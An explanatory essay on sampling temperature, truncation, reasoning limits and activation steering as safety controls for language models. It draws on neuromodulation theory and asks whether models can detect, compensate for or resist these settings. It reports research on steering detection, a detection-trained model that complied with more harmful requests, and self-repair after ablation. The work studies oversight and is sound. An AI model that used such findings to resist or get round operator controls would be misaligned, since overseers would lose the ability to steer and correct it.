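# Inference-time settings as safety controls, and whether language models can resist them

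## The settings and where each one acts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Training fixes the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. After training, the people who run the model can still choose how randomly it picks each piece and how long it writes before it answers. If they have access to the network itself, they can also change how its parts activate. Engineers call these choices inference-time settings, because "inference" means running a trained model.

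Operators mostly use the settings to trade cost against quality. Some settings could also serve as safety controls. For those, it matters whether a model can detect a change to the setting and whether its own computation can undo the effect. The answers depend largely on where in text generation the setting acts.

### One token at a time

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each identified by a number. In an example by Raschka (2026), the phrase "The capital of Germany is" becomes the five tokens 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. The network processes these in a single run, called a forward pass, in which numbers called activations move from layer to layer. The network's final output, produced by the last layer, is a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

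Ordinary software then turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results add up to one. The software draws a token at random in proportion to those probabilities. In Raschka's example, the draw gives 19846, the token for "Berlin". Ten thousand draws would give "Berlin" most of the time and occasionally something else. The software appends the token to the text and uses the longer text as input to the next forward pass. The loop runs until the model produces an end token or the software reaches a length limit.

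*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, expresses the probability of a whole text as a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it. A single unlikely draw therefore changes the context for every later token. The next forward pass receives the drawn token but not the probabilities, random number or settings that produced it.

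### Temperature and truncation

The best-known setting is the sampling temperature, T. The software divides every logit z by T before it applies softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Setting T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Higher values flatten it and lower values sharpen it. An equivalent method that is easier to do by hand is to raise each probability to the power 1/T, then rescale the results so they sum to one. Suppose only three tokens can come next, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

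| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1.12 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is zero when one token is certain. Changing the temperature T changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. If the first token is ten times as likely as the second at T = 1, it is about three times as likely at T = 2 and a hundred times as likely at T = 0.5.

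These shifts compound over a text. If every step offered the same three tokens, a text of a hundred tokens would have a 37 per cent chance of never including the third at T = 1, and less than a one in two thousand chance at T = 2. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them absurd at any given point. Each has a minute probability, but flattening the distribution raises all these probabilities at once.

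Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, measured this effect in practice. They took 2,000 human-written texts with matching prompts and had Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with downloadable weights, write a counterpart to each under 37 sampling configurations. One of their measures was perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is from word to word. The human texts scored 14. The model's texts scored 2.6 at T = 0.5, 38 at T = 1, 612 at T = 1.1 and more than 14,000 at T = 1.3, where much of the output was nonsense. A larger model may well tolerate higher temperatures, but the usable range above T = 1 was narrow here, which could limit the use of high temperature as a control.

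At the other end, as T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding. Welleck and colleagues point out that it may not produce the most probable text overall, because the most probable first token can lead to an improbable continuation. It also may not give the same answer twice on a commercial service. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for customers switching between versions of its Claude models, a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs.

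Truncation removes the long tail of unlikely tokens by setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, the probabilities in the three-token example become 0.909 and 0.091. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens it keeps varies from step to step. With p = 0.95, it keeps two tokens in the example at T = 1. If the software first applies T = 2, the top two probabilities add up to only about 0.93, so top-p keeps all three tokens. The order in which the software applies temperature and truncation can therefore change which tokens remain.

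In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, top-p sampling at 0.95 cut the perplexity of the model's text at T = 1 from 38 to 19. Most of the problems at that temperature evidently came from the unlikely tokens that make up the last few per cent of the distribution.

### Before, inside and after the forward pass

Temperature and truncation act after the forward pass. If an operator runs the same text through the same network at T = 0.5 and at T = 2, every activation and logit is identical. The runs can first differ when a token is sampled, and the settings affect later computation only through the sampled tokens.

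Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they generate this reasoning token by token in the same loop. An operator can limit the reasoning before the forward pass, by adding text to the input that states the limit, or after it, by having the software stop the loop at a fixed count. Anthropic's API (the interface through which customers' programs send requests) offers both: a hard ceiling that the model does not receive, and a budget that it receives as a running countdown.

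Three further interventions act inside the forward pass. The first applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. An operator can override the router's choice or make it partly random. The other two are less targeted and add noise, in the form of small random numbers, either to the activations as they pass between layers or to the weights beforehand. Weight noise is included here because it takes effect during the pass.

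Activation steering adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at some layer. Researchers choose the vector to correspond to some content, such as refusal or a particular topic, and adding it pushes the output toward or away from that content. This makes steering a content intervention, unlike everything else described so far. Temperature, truncation and plain random noise are global settings, which act the same way whatever the text is about.

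| Setting | What the operator changes | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Announced reasoning limit | The text of the input | Before |
| Expert routing | Which sub-networks process a token | Inside |
| Random noise | Activations or weights | Inside |
| Activation steering | Activations, in a chosen direction | Inside |
| Temperature | The divisor of the logits | After |
| Top-k, top-p | Which tokens remain available | After |
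| Enforced reasoning limit | When the loop stops | After |

An inside change also differs from an after change in that it can affect later processing in the same pass. Noise or a steering vector at an early layer alters the numbers that all the later layers process, whereas temperature is applied after the last layer has run.

### Why use settings for safety

The first attraction is that they need no retraining. An operator can change a temperature for a single request and change it back for the next, whereas a new round of training takes time and may alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch. The second is that the operator holds them. A model's output is a list of logits, and no logit rewrites the value of T in the serving software. (That stops being true if the model works as an agent with access to that software.)

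Neither advantage makes a setting safe on its own. Suppose that in the three-token example the first token begins a refusal of a dangerous request and the third begins compliance. At T = 2 the chance of compliance rises from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent, and at T = 0.5 it drops to roughly one in eight thousand. If the two tokens are swapped, so that compliance is the likely continuation, the same low temperature makes compliance nearly certain. Temperature strengthens or weakens whatever preference the logits already contain, so whoever sets it has to know that preference before raising or lowering it.

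The effect of temperature also depends on how much probability the model gives its top token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001, doubling the temperature still leaves the first at about 0.99.

Suppliers already make one change of this kind on a large scale, for labelling rather than control. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude's text, to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when two words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", a random number ordinarily determines the choice. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key combined with the few preceding words, and anyone with the key can later test a text for the pattern.

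Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* describes how the software watermarks text without changing the forward pass or the softmax. It draws a batch of candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament among them, using scores derived from the watermarking key. The watermark can't affect the choice where only one word is right, such as the word after "Principia" in the title of Newton's book, which is Anthropic's example.

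### Who can still turn them

Whoever runs the weights can change every setting in the table, and that includes anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Dubois and colleagues, for example, ran all 37 of their configurations with the standard text-generation function in Hugging Face's software library. Customers of a closed model can't access its activations, weights or routing, and they can change the sampling only as far as the supplier allows.

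Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic's API returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. Anthropic recommends using prompts to guide behaviour instead. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to omit all three parameters, and the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that code which sets them can fail on the small Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

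Some older models still accept custom values. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3, although the company had scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its own API on November 30, 2026. For Claude models that accept a temperature setting on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Request and Response* gives a range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1, so customers can make the distribution sharper than the default but not flatter.

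Anthropic cautions that text from those same six models may not reliably carry the watermark when a customer changes one of the three sampling parameters from its default. One party's setting can therefore weaken another's, so an operator who relies on a control applied when tokens are sampled has to check who else can change the sampling.

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many suppliers' models, accepts the three parameters for Opus 4.7 but silently ignores them. A developer who had built a safeguard on low temperature would get no error message when it stopped working.

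OpenAI's rules are harder to determine. In a post on the company's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user complained that they couldn't find a clear official list of which GPT-5 models accept temperature and top-p. Another user's post, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that more of the reasoning models now accept both parameters, but only if the customer sets reasoning effort to "none".

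If that condition carries over to the GPT-6 generation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept custom sampling settings, because OpenAI's *Model guidance* rules out "none" for them. It allows "none" for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The reseller APIYI tells its customers to remove temperature from chat requests when they move to GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with this. But two forum posts and a reseller's notes are weak evidence, and a developer could check more reliably by sending a test request.

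The evidence for Google is weaker still. *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, from the documentation of a TanStack programming library, includes sample code that passes a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.9 to a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that Google's API accepted both parameters for that model, but it doesn't show what later Gemini models accept.

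## Global signals and content in neuromodulation theory

The brain also has global settings. Small clusters of neurons release chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, across large parts of it, and these change how other neurons respond and learn. In one influential theory, noradrenaline plays the same role as the sampling temperature in a language model. By analogy, one might expect a model to have more trouble resisting a global setting than a push toward particular content. This inference extends the theory, which was meant to explain how animals learn and choose and does not address the control of AI systems.

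### Broadcast signals and gain

Most rapid communication in the brain runs from point to point. A neuron releases a transmitter, usually glutamate or GABA, at a synapse, its junction with another neuron. Within milliseconds, glutamate makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and GABA makes it less likely. The content of such a signal depends on which neurons are connected. If a neuron that responds to vertical bars of light connects to neurons that move the hand, its firing can make the hand move when a vertical bar appears.

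A small number of cells can supply neuromodulators to much of the brain. The best-studied source is the locus coeruleus, a cluster of neurons in the brainstem that makes noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American usage). According to *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function* (Aston-Jones and Cohen, 2005), it has only about 16,000 neurons on each side of the human brain, yet it supplies all the noradrenaline in the cerebral cortex, the cerebellar cortex and the hippocampus. Its fibres carry impulses slowly, typically at less than a metre per second. Some of them may release noradrenaline at sites with no synapse, and it can then drift to nearby neurons.

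So few cells can't send each cortical neuron its own message, but they can change how each neuron treats the messages it already receives. In many brain areas, noradrenaline strengthens a neuron's responses to its inputs, whether those inputs excite or inhibit it, and reduces its background firing. Modellers describe this as a change of gain. If x is the net input to a model neuron and g is its gain, the neuron's activity is

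$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-gx}}$$

| Net input x | Activity at g = 1 | Activity at g = 2 | Activity at g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Higher gain pushes activity toward 1 for positive inputs and toward 0 for negative ones. A larger input produces more activity than a smaller one, whatever the gain. The neuron in the earlier example would still respond more to vertical bars than to horizontal ones, but the difference would be sharper.

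A result that holds for one neuron doesn't always hold for a network, where applying the same gain to every neuron can reverse a choice. Suppose action A receives 1.5 times the activity of one neuron whose input is 2, while action B receives the summed activity of two neurons whose inputs are 0.5 each. At a gain of 1, A receives 1.32 and B receives 1.24, so the network chooses A. At a gain of 4, A's neuron is close to its maximum activity, so A receives only 1.50 while B receives 1.76, and the network chooses B.

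A uniform change inside a network is less neutral than one at its output, because later layers process the changed signals. Dividing a language model's logits by a temperature happens at the output, with no further layer after it. *Could LC-NE-Dependent Adjustment of Neural Gain Drive Functional Brain Network Reorganization?* discusses a larger-scale version of the internal effect, in which rapid changes of gain alter which brain regions work together.

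### Doya's four settings

The best-known attempt to say which setting each neuromodulator controls is *Metalearning and Neuromodulation* (2002), by Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist in Japan. Its equations and four hypotheses had already appeared in his 1999 conference abstract, *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*.

Doya started from a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Several numbers, called hyperparameters, determine how the agent learns, and a human expert usually has to tune them for each task. Animals adjust to unfamiliar surroundings without an expert, and Doya proposed that neuromodulators do the tuning for them.

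The agent's central quantity is the value of a state s, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(s_t) = E[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\,]$$

Here r is the reward at each step, E is the average over possible outcomes, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a rat can have three pellets now or ten pellets five steps later. With γ = 0.9, the delayed pellets are worth 5.9, so the rat should wait. With γ = 0.7, they are worth 1.7, so it should take the three. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from an online textbook by Doya's institute, OIST, gives a rule of thumb that for a goal n steps away, γ should be about 1 − 1/n. For five steps that is 0.8, just high enough that the rat should wait.

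After each action the agent compares what happened with what it had predicted. The difference is the reward prediction error, δ:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

It then corrects its estimate by a fraction α of that error, where α is the learning rate:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

An agent that predicted a reward of 2, received 3, and expects no further reward has a prediction error of 1. It raises its estimate to 2.1 if the learning rate α is 0.1, and to 2.5 if α is 0.5. The estimate is an average over roughly the last 1/α outcomes, so a high learning rate helps when the environment is changing, while a low one limits the effect of chance outcomes.

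To choose an action, the agent uses the same softmax formula as a language model's sampler, with action values Q in place of logits and the inverse temperature β in place of 1/T:

$$P(a_i) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta Q_j)}$$

If an agent chooses between two levers worth 3 and 2, it presses each half the time at β = 0. It presses the lever worth 3 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 98 per cent of the time at β = 4. The gain table has the same figures for an input of 1, because a softmax choice between two options reduces to the gain formula, with the difference in value as the input and β as the gain.

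| Neuromodulator | Quantity in Doya's mapping | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error, δ | The agent raises its estimate of value |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Distant rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | The agent picks the best-looking action more often |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | Recent outcomes count for more |

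Dopamine differs from the others in this list because it signals the prediction error, which is computed anew for each event, whereas the other three quantities govern how the agent handles every event. Dopamine's place in the list is also the best supported. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024) recount in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* that decades of experiments link dopamine signals in the midbrain to the prediction error. Activity goes up when a reward exceeds the prediction and down when it falls short.

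The evidence for serotonin is more mixed. The OIST chapter cites recordings in which serotonin neurons fired more while rats waited for food or water, and later experiments in which stimulating these neurons with light made animals more willing to wait. But it also cites work that links the same neurons to flexible switching and to the learning rate.

Only one of the four quantities, the inverse temperature, has a direct counterpart among a language model's sampling settings. The model's weights don't change while it answers a user, so it uses no learning rate or prediction error, and a sampler that draws one token at a time doesn't account for future rewards.

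### Rival accounts of noradrenaline and acetylcholine

In Doya's mapping, only the level of noradrenaline matters, and more of it makes choices less random. Aston-Jones and Cohen argue that the pattern of release matters too. Much of their evidence comes from monkeys that had to release a lever when they saw a target, such as a vertical bar of light, and keep holding it when they saw a distractor, such as a horizontal bar. Targets appeared in 20 per cent of trials.

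In the phasic mode, when a monkey performed well, its locus coeruleus neurons fired at a moderate background rate and gave a short burst about 100 milliseconds after each target, some 200 milliseconds before the lever release. Distractors produced little or no response. When the experimenters swapped target and distractor, the bursts switched to the new target before the monkey's behaviour had settled. At other times, in the tonic mode, the background rate rose, the bursts faded and the monkey made more false alarms.

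Experiments with small drug injections into the locus coeruleus suggest that its firing pattern affects performance rather than merely accompanying it. Clonidine lowered background firing and improved the performance of an unusually distractible monkey, while pilocarpine raised background firing and disrupted the performance of monkeys that had been making no errors. Aston-Jones and Cohen call this evidence preliminary.

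According to adaptive gain theory, a burst of firing raises gain throughout the cortex just after a decision has formed, which helps the animal carry out the chosen response. High background firing raises gain all the time, including for irrelevant stimuli. This hurts performance on the current task but makes the animal more likely to find something better, which is useful once the task is no longer rewarding.

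The two theories can therefore predict opposite effects. More noradrenaline should make choices more consistent on Doya's mapping but less consistent in the tonic mode. Lee and colleagues built a learning algorithm on Doya's mapping but reversed this part, linking noradrenaline to 1/β, because they were considering the background level, while Doya had based the argument on the bursts.

Experiments on people haven't settled whether sustained high noradrenaline increases exploration. In *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, researchers gave volunteers atomoxetine, intending to keep noradrenaline high, and exploration went down. One explanation they offer is that the drug strengthened bursts of noradrenaline release.

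*Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* reports that noradrenaline influenced only the crudest kind of exploration, in which people choose at random and disregard what they have learned. It found no effect on novelty-seeking or more calculated exploration. This random exploration resembles a rule described by Doya (2008) in *Modulators of decision making*, in which an agent picks the action that looks best but makes a small, fixed share of its choices at random. It is less like a change in β, which keeps better actions more probable than worse ones.

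In *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty*, Yu and Dayan propose that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of predictions in a familiar situation. Noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, a sign that the situation itself has changed. Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with London's weather. Temperatures vary within any season, but a temperature that doesn't fit the season at all suggests that something else has changed.

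Yu and Dayan's model tracks a hidden quantity that drifts a little at every step and occasionally jumps. It keeps a best estimate m and a variance σ², which stands for the acetylcholine level. In a simplified one-dimensional form, an observation x with noise variance τ² moves the estimate as follows:

$$m \leftarrow m + K(x - m), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

K acts as a learning rate. If σ² is 1 and τ² is 9, K is 0.1, and a single observation has little influence. When an observation differs from the prediction by much more than the current uncertainty can explain, the noradrenaline signal crosses a threshold and the model adds a large amount to σ². If it adds 26, K rises to 0.75 and the old estimate has little weight.

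In this model, acetylcholine and noradrenaline both speed up learning and reduce the influence of prior expectations on perception. High acetylcholine makes any given surprise look smaller, which weakens the noradrenaline signal, while a strong noradrenaline signal raises uncertainty and therefore acetylcholine. The model is thus incompatible with Doya's rule of one chemical per setting.

Yu and Dayan find some support for their theory in animal studies. When experimenters change the rules of a task, both chemicals rise, but noradrenaline soon drops back while acetylcholine stays up for longer. They offer the theory as a complement to others and don't claim that this is noradrenaline's only role.

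### A drug experiment on the learning rate

Researchers can test such theories in people by changing the chemicals with a drug and estimating the settings from behaviour. Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019), in *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, used methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. It blocks the transporters that clear dopamine and noradrenaline, so more of both stays outside the neurons. In a double-blind design, 102 participants took 20 milligrams on one day and a placebo on another, with half taking the drug first.

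Each day they played a game, choosing between a blue and a green box to win points. The chance that blue would win ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. In stable phases it stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials, and in volatile phases it changed every 10 to 30. A good player learns faster in volatile phases, because old outcomes soon become misleading. A frame around one of the boxes offered advice, and its reliability also went through stable and volatile phases. Participants could learn about the boxes from direct experience and about the advice by inference.

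The researchers fitted a version of the update rule above to each person's choices. For learning about the boxes, the average learning rates were:

| | Stable phases | Volatile phases |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.331 | 0.329 |
| Methylphenidate | 0.299 | 0.353 |

On placebo, people learned at the same rate in stable and volatile phases. On the drug, they learned faster in the volatile phases, and the difference between phases was significantly larger than on placebo (p = 0.015). An ideal player would have used learning rates of about 0.16 in stable phases and 0.21 in volatile ones. The average participant's rates were higher than these both on placebo and on the drug, which means they gave too much weight to single outcomes.

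One learning rate rose on the drug and the other fell, though neither change was significant by itself. A drug that simply raised learning rates should have raised both, so the result suggests that this one acted on the process that fits the learning rate to the situation. The inverse temperature hardly changed, at 3.35 on the drug and 3.09 on placebo (p = 0.25), although under Doya's mapping extra noradrenaline should raise it. Accuracy was 69 per cent on both days.

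The experiment supports the general idea that these chemicals help tune learning. It is weak evidence for which chemical controls which setting, because methylphenidate affects two of the four chemicals at once.

The drug had no significant effect on learning about the advice, and the contrast between the two kinds of learning was significant (p = 0.010). So a drug taken by mouth, and not targeted at any particular circuit, affected behaviour selectively.

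### Global delivery, selective effects

Timing is one way a global signal can be selective. A burst from the locus coeruleus reaches most of the cortex, but its timing depends on what the animal has just seen. Aston-Jones and Cohen describe a computer model in which 250 simulated locus coeruleus neurons receive input from the unit that represents the target and send output to every unit involved in the task. Because the burst arrives while the target's unit is most active, a uniform rise in gain favours the response to the target. An operator could get a similar result from a language model by changing the temperature only when the text reaches a certain topic, though the setting would still apply uniformly at each token.

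A chemical's effect also depends on the receptors, the proteins to which it binds. Noradrenaline tends to excite neurons through alpha-1 receptors and inhibit them through alpha-2 receptors, and serotonin has seven major types of receptor. Yu and Dayan call the local effects of acetylcholine and noradrenaline "confusingly diverse". Within a small patch of cortex, either chemical can strengthen or weaken synapses, depending on the cell and on whether that cell is responding to a stimulus. The locus coeruleus fibres that supply noradrenaline are also unevenly distributed, and are especially dense in areas for attention and movement.

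The effect of serotonin on waiting depends on which brain area receives it. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers used light to stimulate serotonin fibres in one target area at a time while mice waited for a reward. In the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to evaluate rewards, stimulation prolonged waiting nearly as much as stimulating the source of the fibres did. In the medial prefrontal cortex, it prolonged waiting only when the timing of the reward was uncertain, and in the nucleus accumbens it had no effect on waiting.

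The review also reports that unpleasant events make serotonin neurons that project to the central amygdala fire more and those that project to the orbitofrontal cortex fire less. Activating the neurons that project to the amygdala made animals more anxious in open spaces. Through this pathway, serotonin acts much like a content intervention because it pushes the animal toward a particular kind of behaviour.

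Doya and colleagues conclude that the serotonin system is "by no means uniform". Their revised theory conjectures that serotonin signals the amount of time and resources an animal has. An animal with more time should learn more slowly, explore more and give more weight to distant rewards, so serotonin would influence three settings that Doya had originally assigned to three separate chemicals.

Lee and colleagues still build on the original mapping, but they call it "potentially overly simplistic" and find the evidence on serotonin too scattered to include in their framework.

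The division between global signals and content is clearest in the equations, where β multiplies every action value by the same factor and contains no information about any particular action. In living tissue, "global" fairly describes how widely a chemical spreads, but the chemical's effect on behaviour also depends on when it arrives and which receptors it binds to.

### Feedback and tolerance

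Brains also counteract changes in their own chemistry. Locus coeruleus neurons inhibit one another with noradrenaline, and inhibitory alpha-2 receptors are the most common type there. A rise in noradrenaline therefore reduces the firing that releases it. Clonidine, the drug that helped the distractible monkey, activates these receptors. Serotonin neurons also have feedback, and Doya suggested in 2008 that it might be one reason studies of serotonin drugs and impulsive choice had produced such mixed results.

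If a drug stays in the body for days or weeks, the body often adjusts further and the drug's effect shrinks, which pharmacologists call tolerance. Overstimulated neurons tend to make their receptors less sensitive or withdraw some from the cell surface, and downstream circuits can also shift their balance.

In a rough model, a chemical's effect is its amount multiplied by the sensitivity of its receptors, and both start at 1. A drug doubles the amount, so the effect rises to 2. Sensitivity then falls to one half, and the effect returns to 1. If the person stops taking the drug, the amount returns to 1 but sensitivity is still one half, so the effect drops to 0.5 until the receptors recover. This drop is a simple picture of withdrawal. It also shows that the brain had been compensating, because someone the drug had never affected would notice nothing on stopping.

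Each neuron only has to respond to its own level of stimulation for this to happen, so the brain doesn't have to identify the drug. Feedback can also delay a drug's benefit, which is a common explanation of why many antidepressants take weeks to work. These drugs raise serotonin quickly, but serotonin neurons respond by firing less, and the full effect appears only after the receptors that trigger this feedback become less sensitive.

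The effect of a lasting signal can sometimes reverse. Doya and colleagues cite an experiment in which brief stimulation of serotonin neurons made animals move around less, while repeated stimulation over three weeks made them move around persistently more. This isn't tolerance in the strict sense, because the effect reversed rather than faded, but it shows that the response to a widely released chemical can change a great deal when the signal continues.

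Tolerance is also uneven. People who take opioids for a long time usually become tolerant to the pain relief but much less so to the constipation. The brain can compensate even for a chemical that acts widely, and it may offset one effect while leaving another almost untouched.

### Who controls the level

The cortex also influences how much noradrenaline it receives from the locus coeruleus. Aston-Jones and Cohen describe strong, direct connections to the locus coeruleus from two frontal areas, the anterior cingulate and the orbitofrontal cortex. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, a review of models and experiments, links the anterior cingulate mainly to cost and conflict and the orbitofrontal cortex to reward. Aston-Jones and Cohen propose that these areas push the locus coeruleus into its tonic mode when a task stops being worth the effort.

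A language model has no such connection to its sampler, because the operator or the supplier chooses T. The setting is more like a drug than the brain's own noradrenaline in that it comes from outside. But tissue can adapt to a drug, whereas neither the sampler nor the model's fixed weights contain anything like a receptor that could develop tolerance. The model could adjust only through the text it reads or through further training.

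Designers also control ordinary reinforcement-learning programs from outside. They often start the programs with highly random behaviour and reduce the randomness on a fixed schedule. Aston-Jones and Cohen object that such schedules typically can't respond when a source of reward runs out, and Doya also objected to hyperparameters that a human expert must tune. Both theories are meant to explain how a brain manages without anyone outside it choosing the settings, whereas someone outside a language model must choose the settings for its sampler.

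## Detecting a setting, compensating for it and being unaffected by it

Suppose a room is at 20 degrees and someone opens a window that would cool it by 5. If the only safeguard is a sensor on the window frame, an alarm sounds but the room still drops to 15. If the room has a thermostat and a heater that can add at most 3 degrees, it settles at 18, and 2 degrees of the window's effect remain. The thermostat measures only the room's temperature, so it would respond the same way to a cold night. If the window opens onto a corridor that is also at 20 degrees, the room stays at 20 without needing an alarm or a heater.

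A language model can detect a change of setting, compensate for it or be insensitive to it. It detects the change if its later computation or output depends on the change in a way that identifies it. It compensates if its own computation changes in a way that reduces the effect on its behaviour. It is insensitive if its behaviour stays the same without any such adjustment.

Compensation and insensitivity can look alike from outside, because both keep behaviour close to normal. We can separate them by writing b(s, r) for the behaviour when the setting is s and the rest of the system responds with r. The normal setting and response are s₀ and r₀, and r_s is the response when the setting is changed to s.

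$$\text{full effect} = b(s, r_0) - b(s_0, r_0)$$

$$\text{remaining effect} = b(s, r_s) - b(s_0, r_0)$$

For the room with the heater, the full effect is −5 degrees and the remaining effect is −2, so the heater has compensated for 60 per cent of the full effect. A system is insensitive if the full effect is zero. Researchers can measure the full effect by holding the system's response at its normal value and then changing the setting. Neither the full effect nor the remaining effect depends on whether anything in the system detects the change, so detection is a separate question.

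### Detection without compensation, and the reverse

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven language models to report whether someone had added a steering vector to their activations, and which concept it represented. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections of concepts it had not been trained on, and gave no false alarms on clean inputs.

The researchers then put 150 factual questions to five of the models while steering them toward a wrong answer. Steering succeeded 34.8 per cent of the time with the detection-trained Qwen and 21.2 per cent with the original. The other four models also became easier to steer after the training. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models produce gibberish, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer. The extra training also seems to have weakened the models generally, since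 the trained Qwen complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests without any steering, against 1 per cent before. The experiment shows that a model can detect an intervention very well and still not resist it, but given these other explanations, it doesn't show that detection makes a model more vulnerable.

Studies that delete parts of a model show the reverse case, compensation with no sign of detection. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, help supply the answer "Mary". Deleting all three changes the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. The researchers then used the freezing test described above. They deleted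 the three heads but froze the likely backups at their normal outputs, and the lead shrank sharply.

Such self-repair is usually incomplete. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If deleting the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3, or 60 per cent. In their experiments on ordinary text, the amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model overcorrected. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports self-repair even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful.

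It may be wrong to picture these backups as waiting for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that seem to step in were pushing against the deleted part all along. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. They then varied that signal gradually instead of deleting it. In the range from normal to fully reversed, the contribution E of a later unit followed a straight line:

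$$E = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. Each unit has one fixed slope γ but two fixed values of a, one for true statements and one for false ones. With only one value of a, the line failed to predict new measurements in Mistral, one of the four models. A unit with a = 1 and γ = −2 opposes the verdict by 1 when the signal is normal and supports it by 1 when the signal is absent. Of 81 later units, chosen for their links to words for truth and falsity, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

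This is still compensation by the freezing test, because holding such a unit at its normal output would make the loss worse. A thermostat also compensates by following a fixed rule, and only the amount of heating changes. But the finding suggests that a model will offset a disturbance only if the disturbance passes through a connection that already pushes the other way, so a model that can withstand the loss of an attention head may not withstand a change in its temperature setting.

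### What resistance requires

A model resists a setting in the strong sense if it adjusts during use to keep its behaviour what it would have been without the change in setting. To do this, it needs a signal that the setting has changed, a way to counteract the change, enough range to offset it fully, and a goal or training pressure that favours doing so. The thermostat has a thermometer, a heater and a target of 20 degrees, so it lacks only the range to offset the change fully. With a target of 15 degrees, it would also lack a goal that required it to respond.

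The need for a signal has a mathematical form. In the simplest example from Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a system is in state 0 or 1 and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A controller that can't observe the state can't make the result any more predictable. One that can observe it can always produce a 0, and so removes one bit of uncertainty. In general,

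$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I$$

where ΔH is the reduction in uncertainty, with observation (closed) or without it (open), and I is the information the controller has gathered about the system. The open term matters, because acting blindly sometimes works well. If the window is open all winter, someone can leave the heater at full power and throw the thermometer away.

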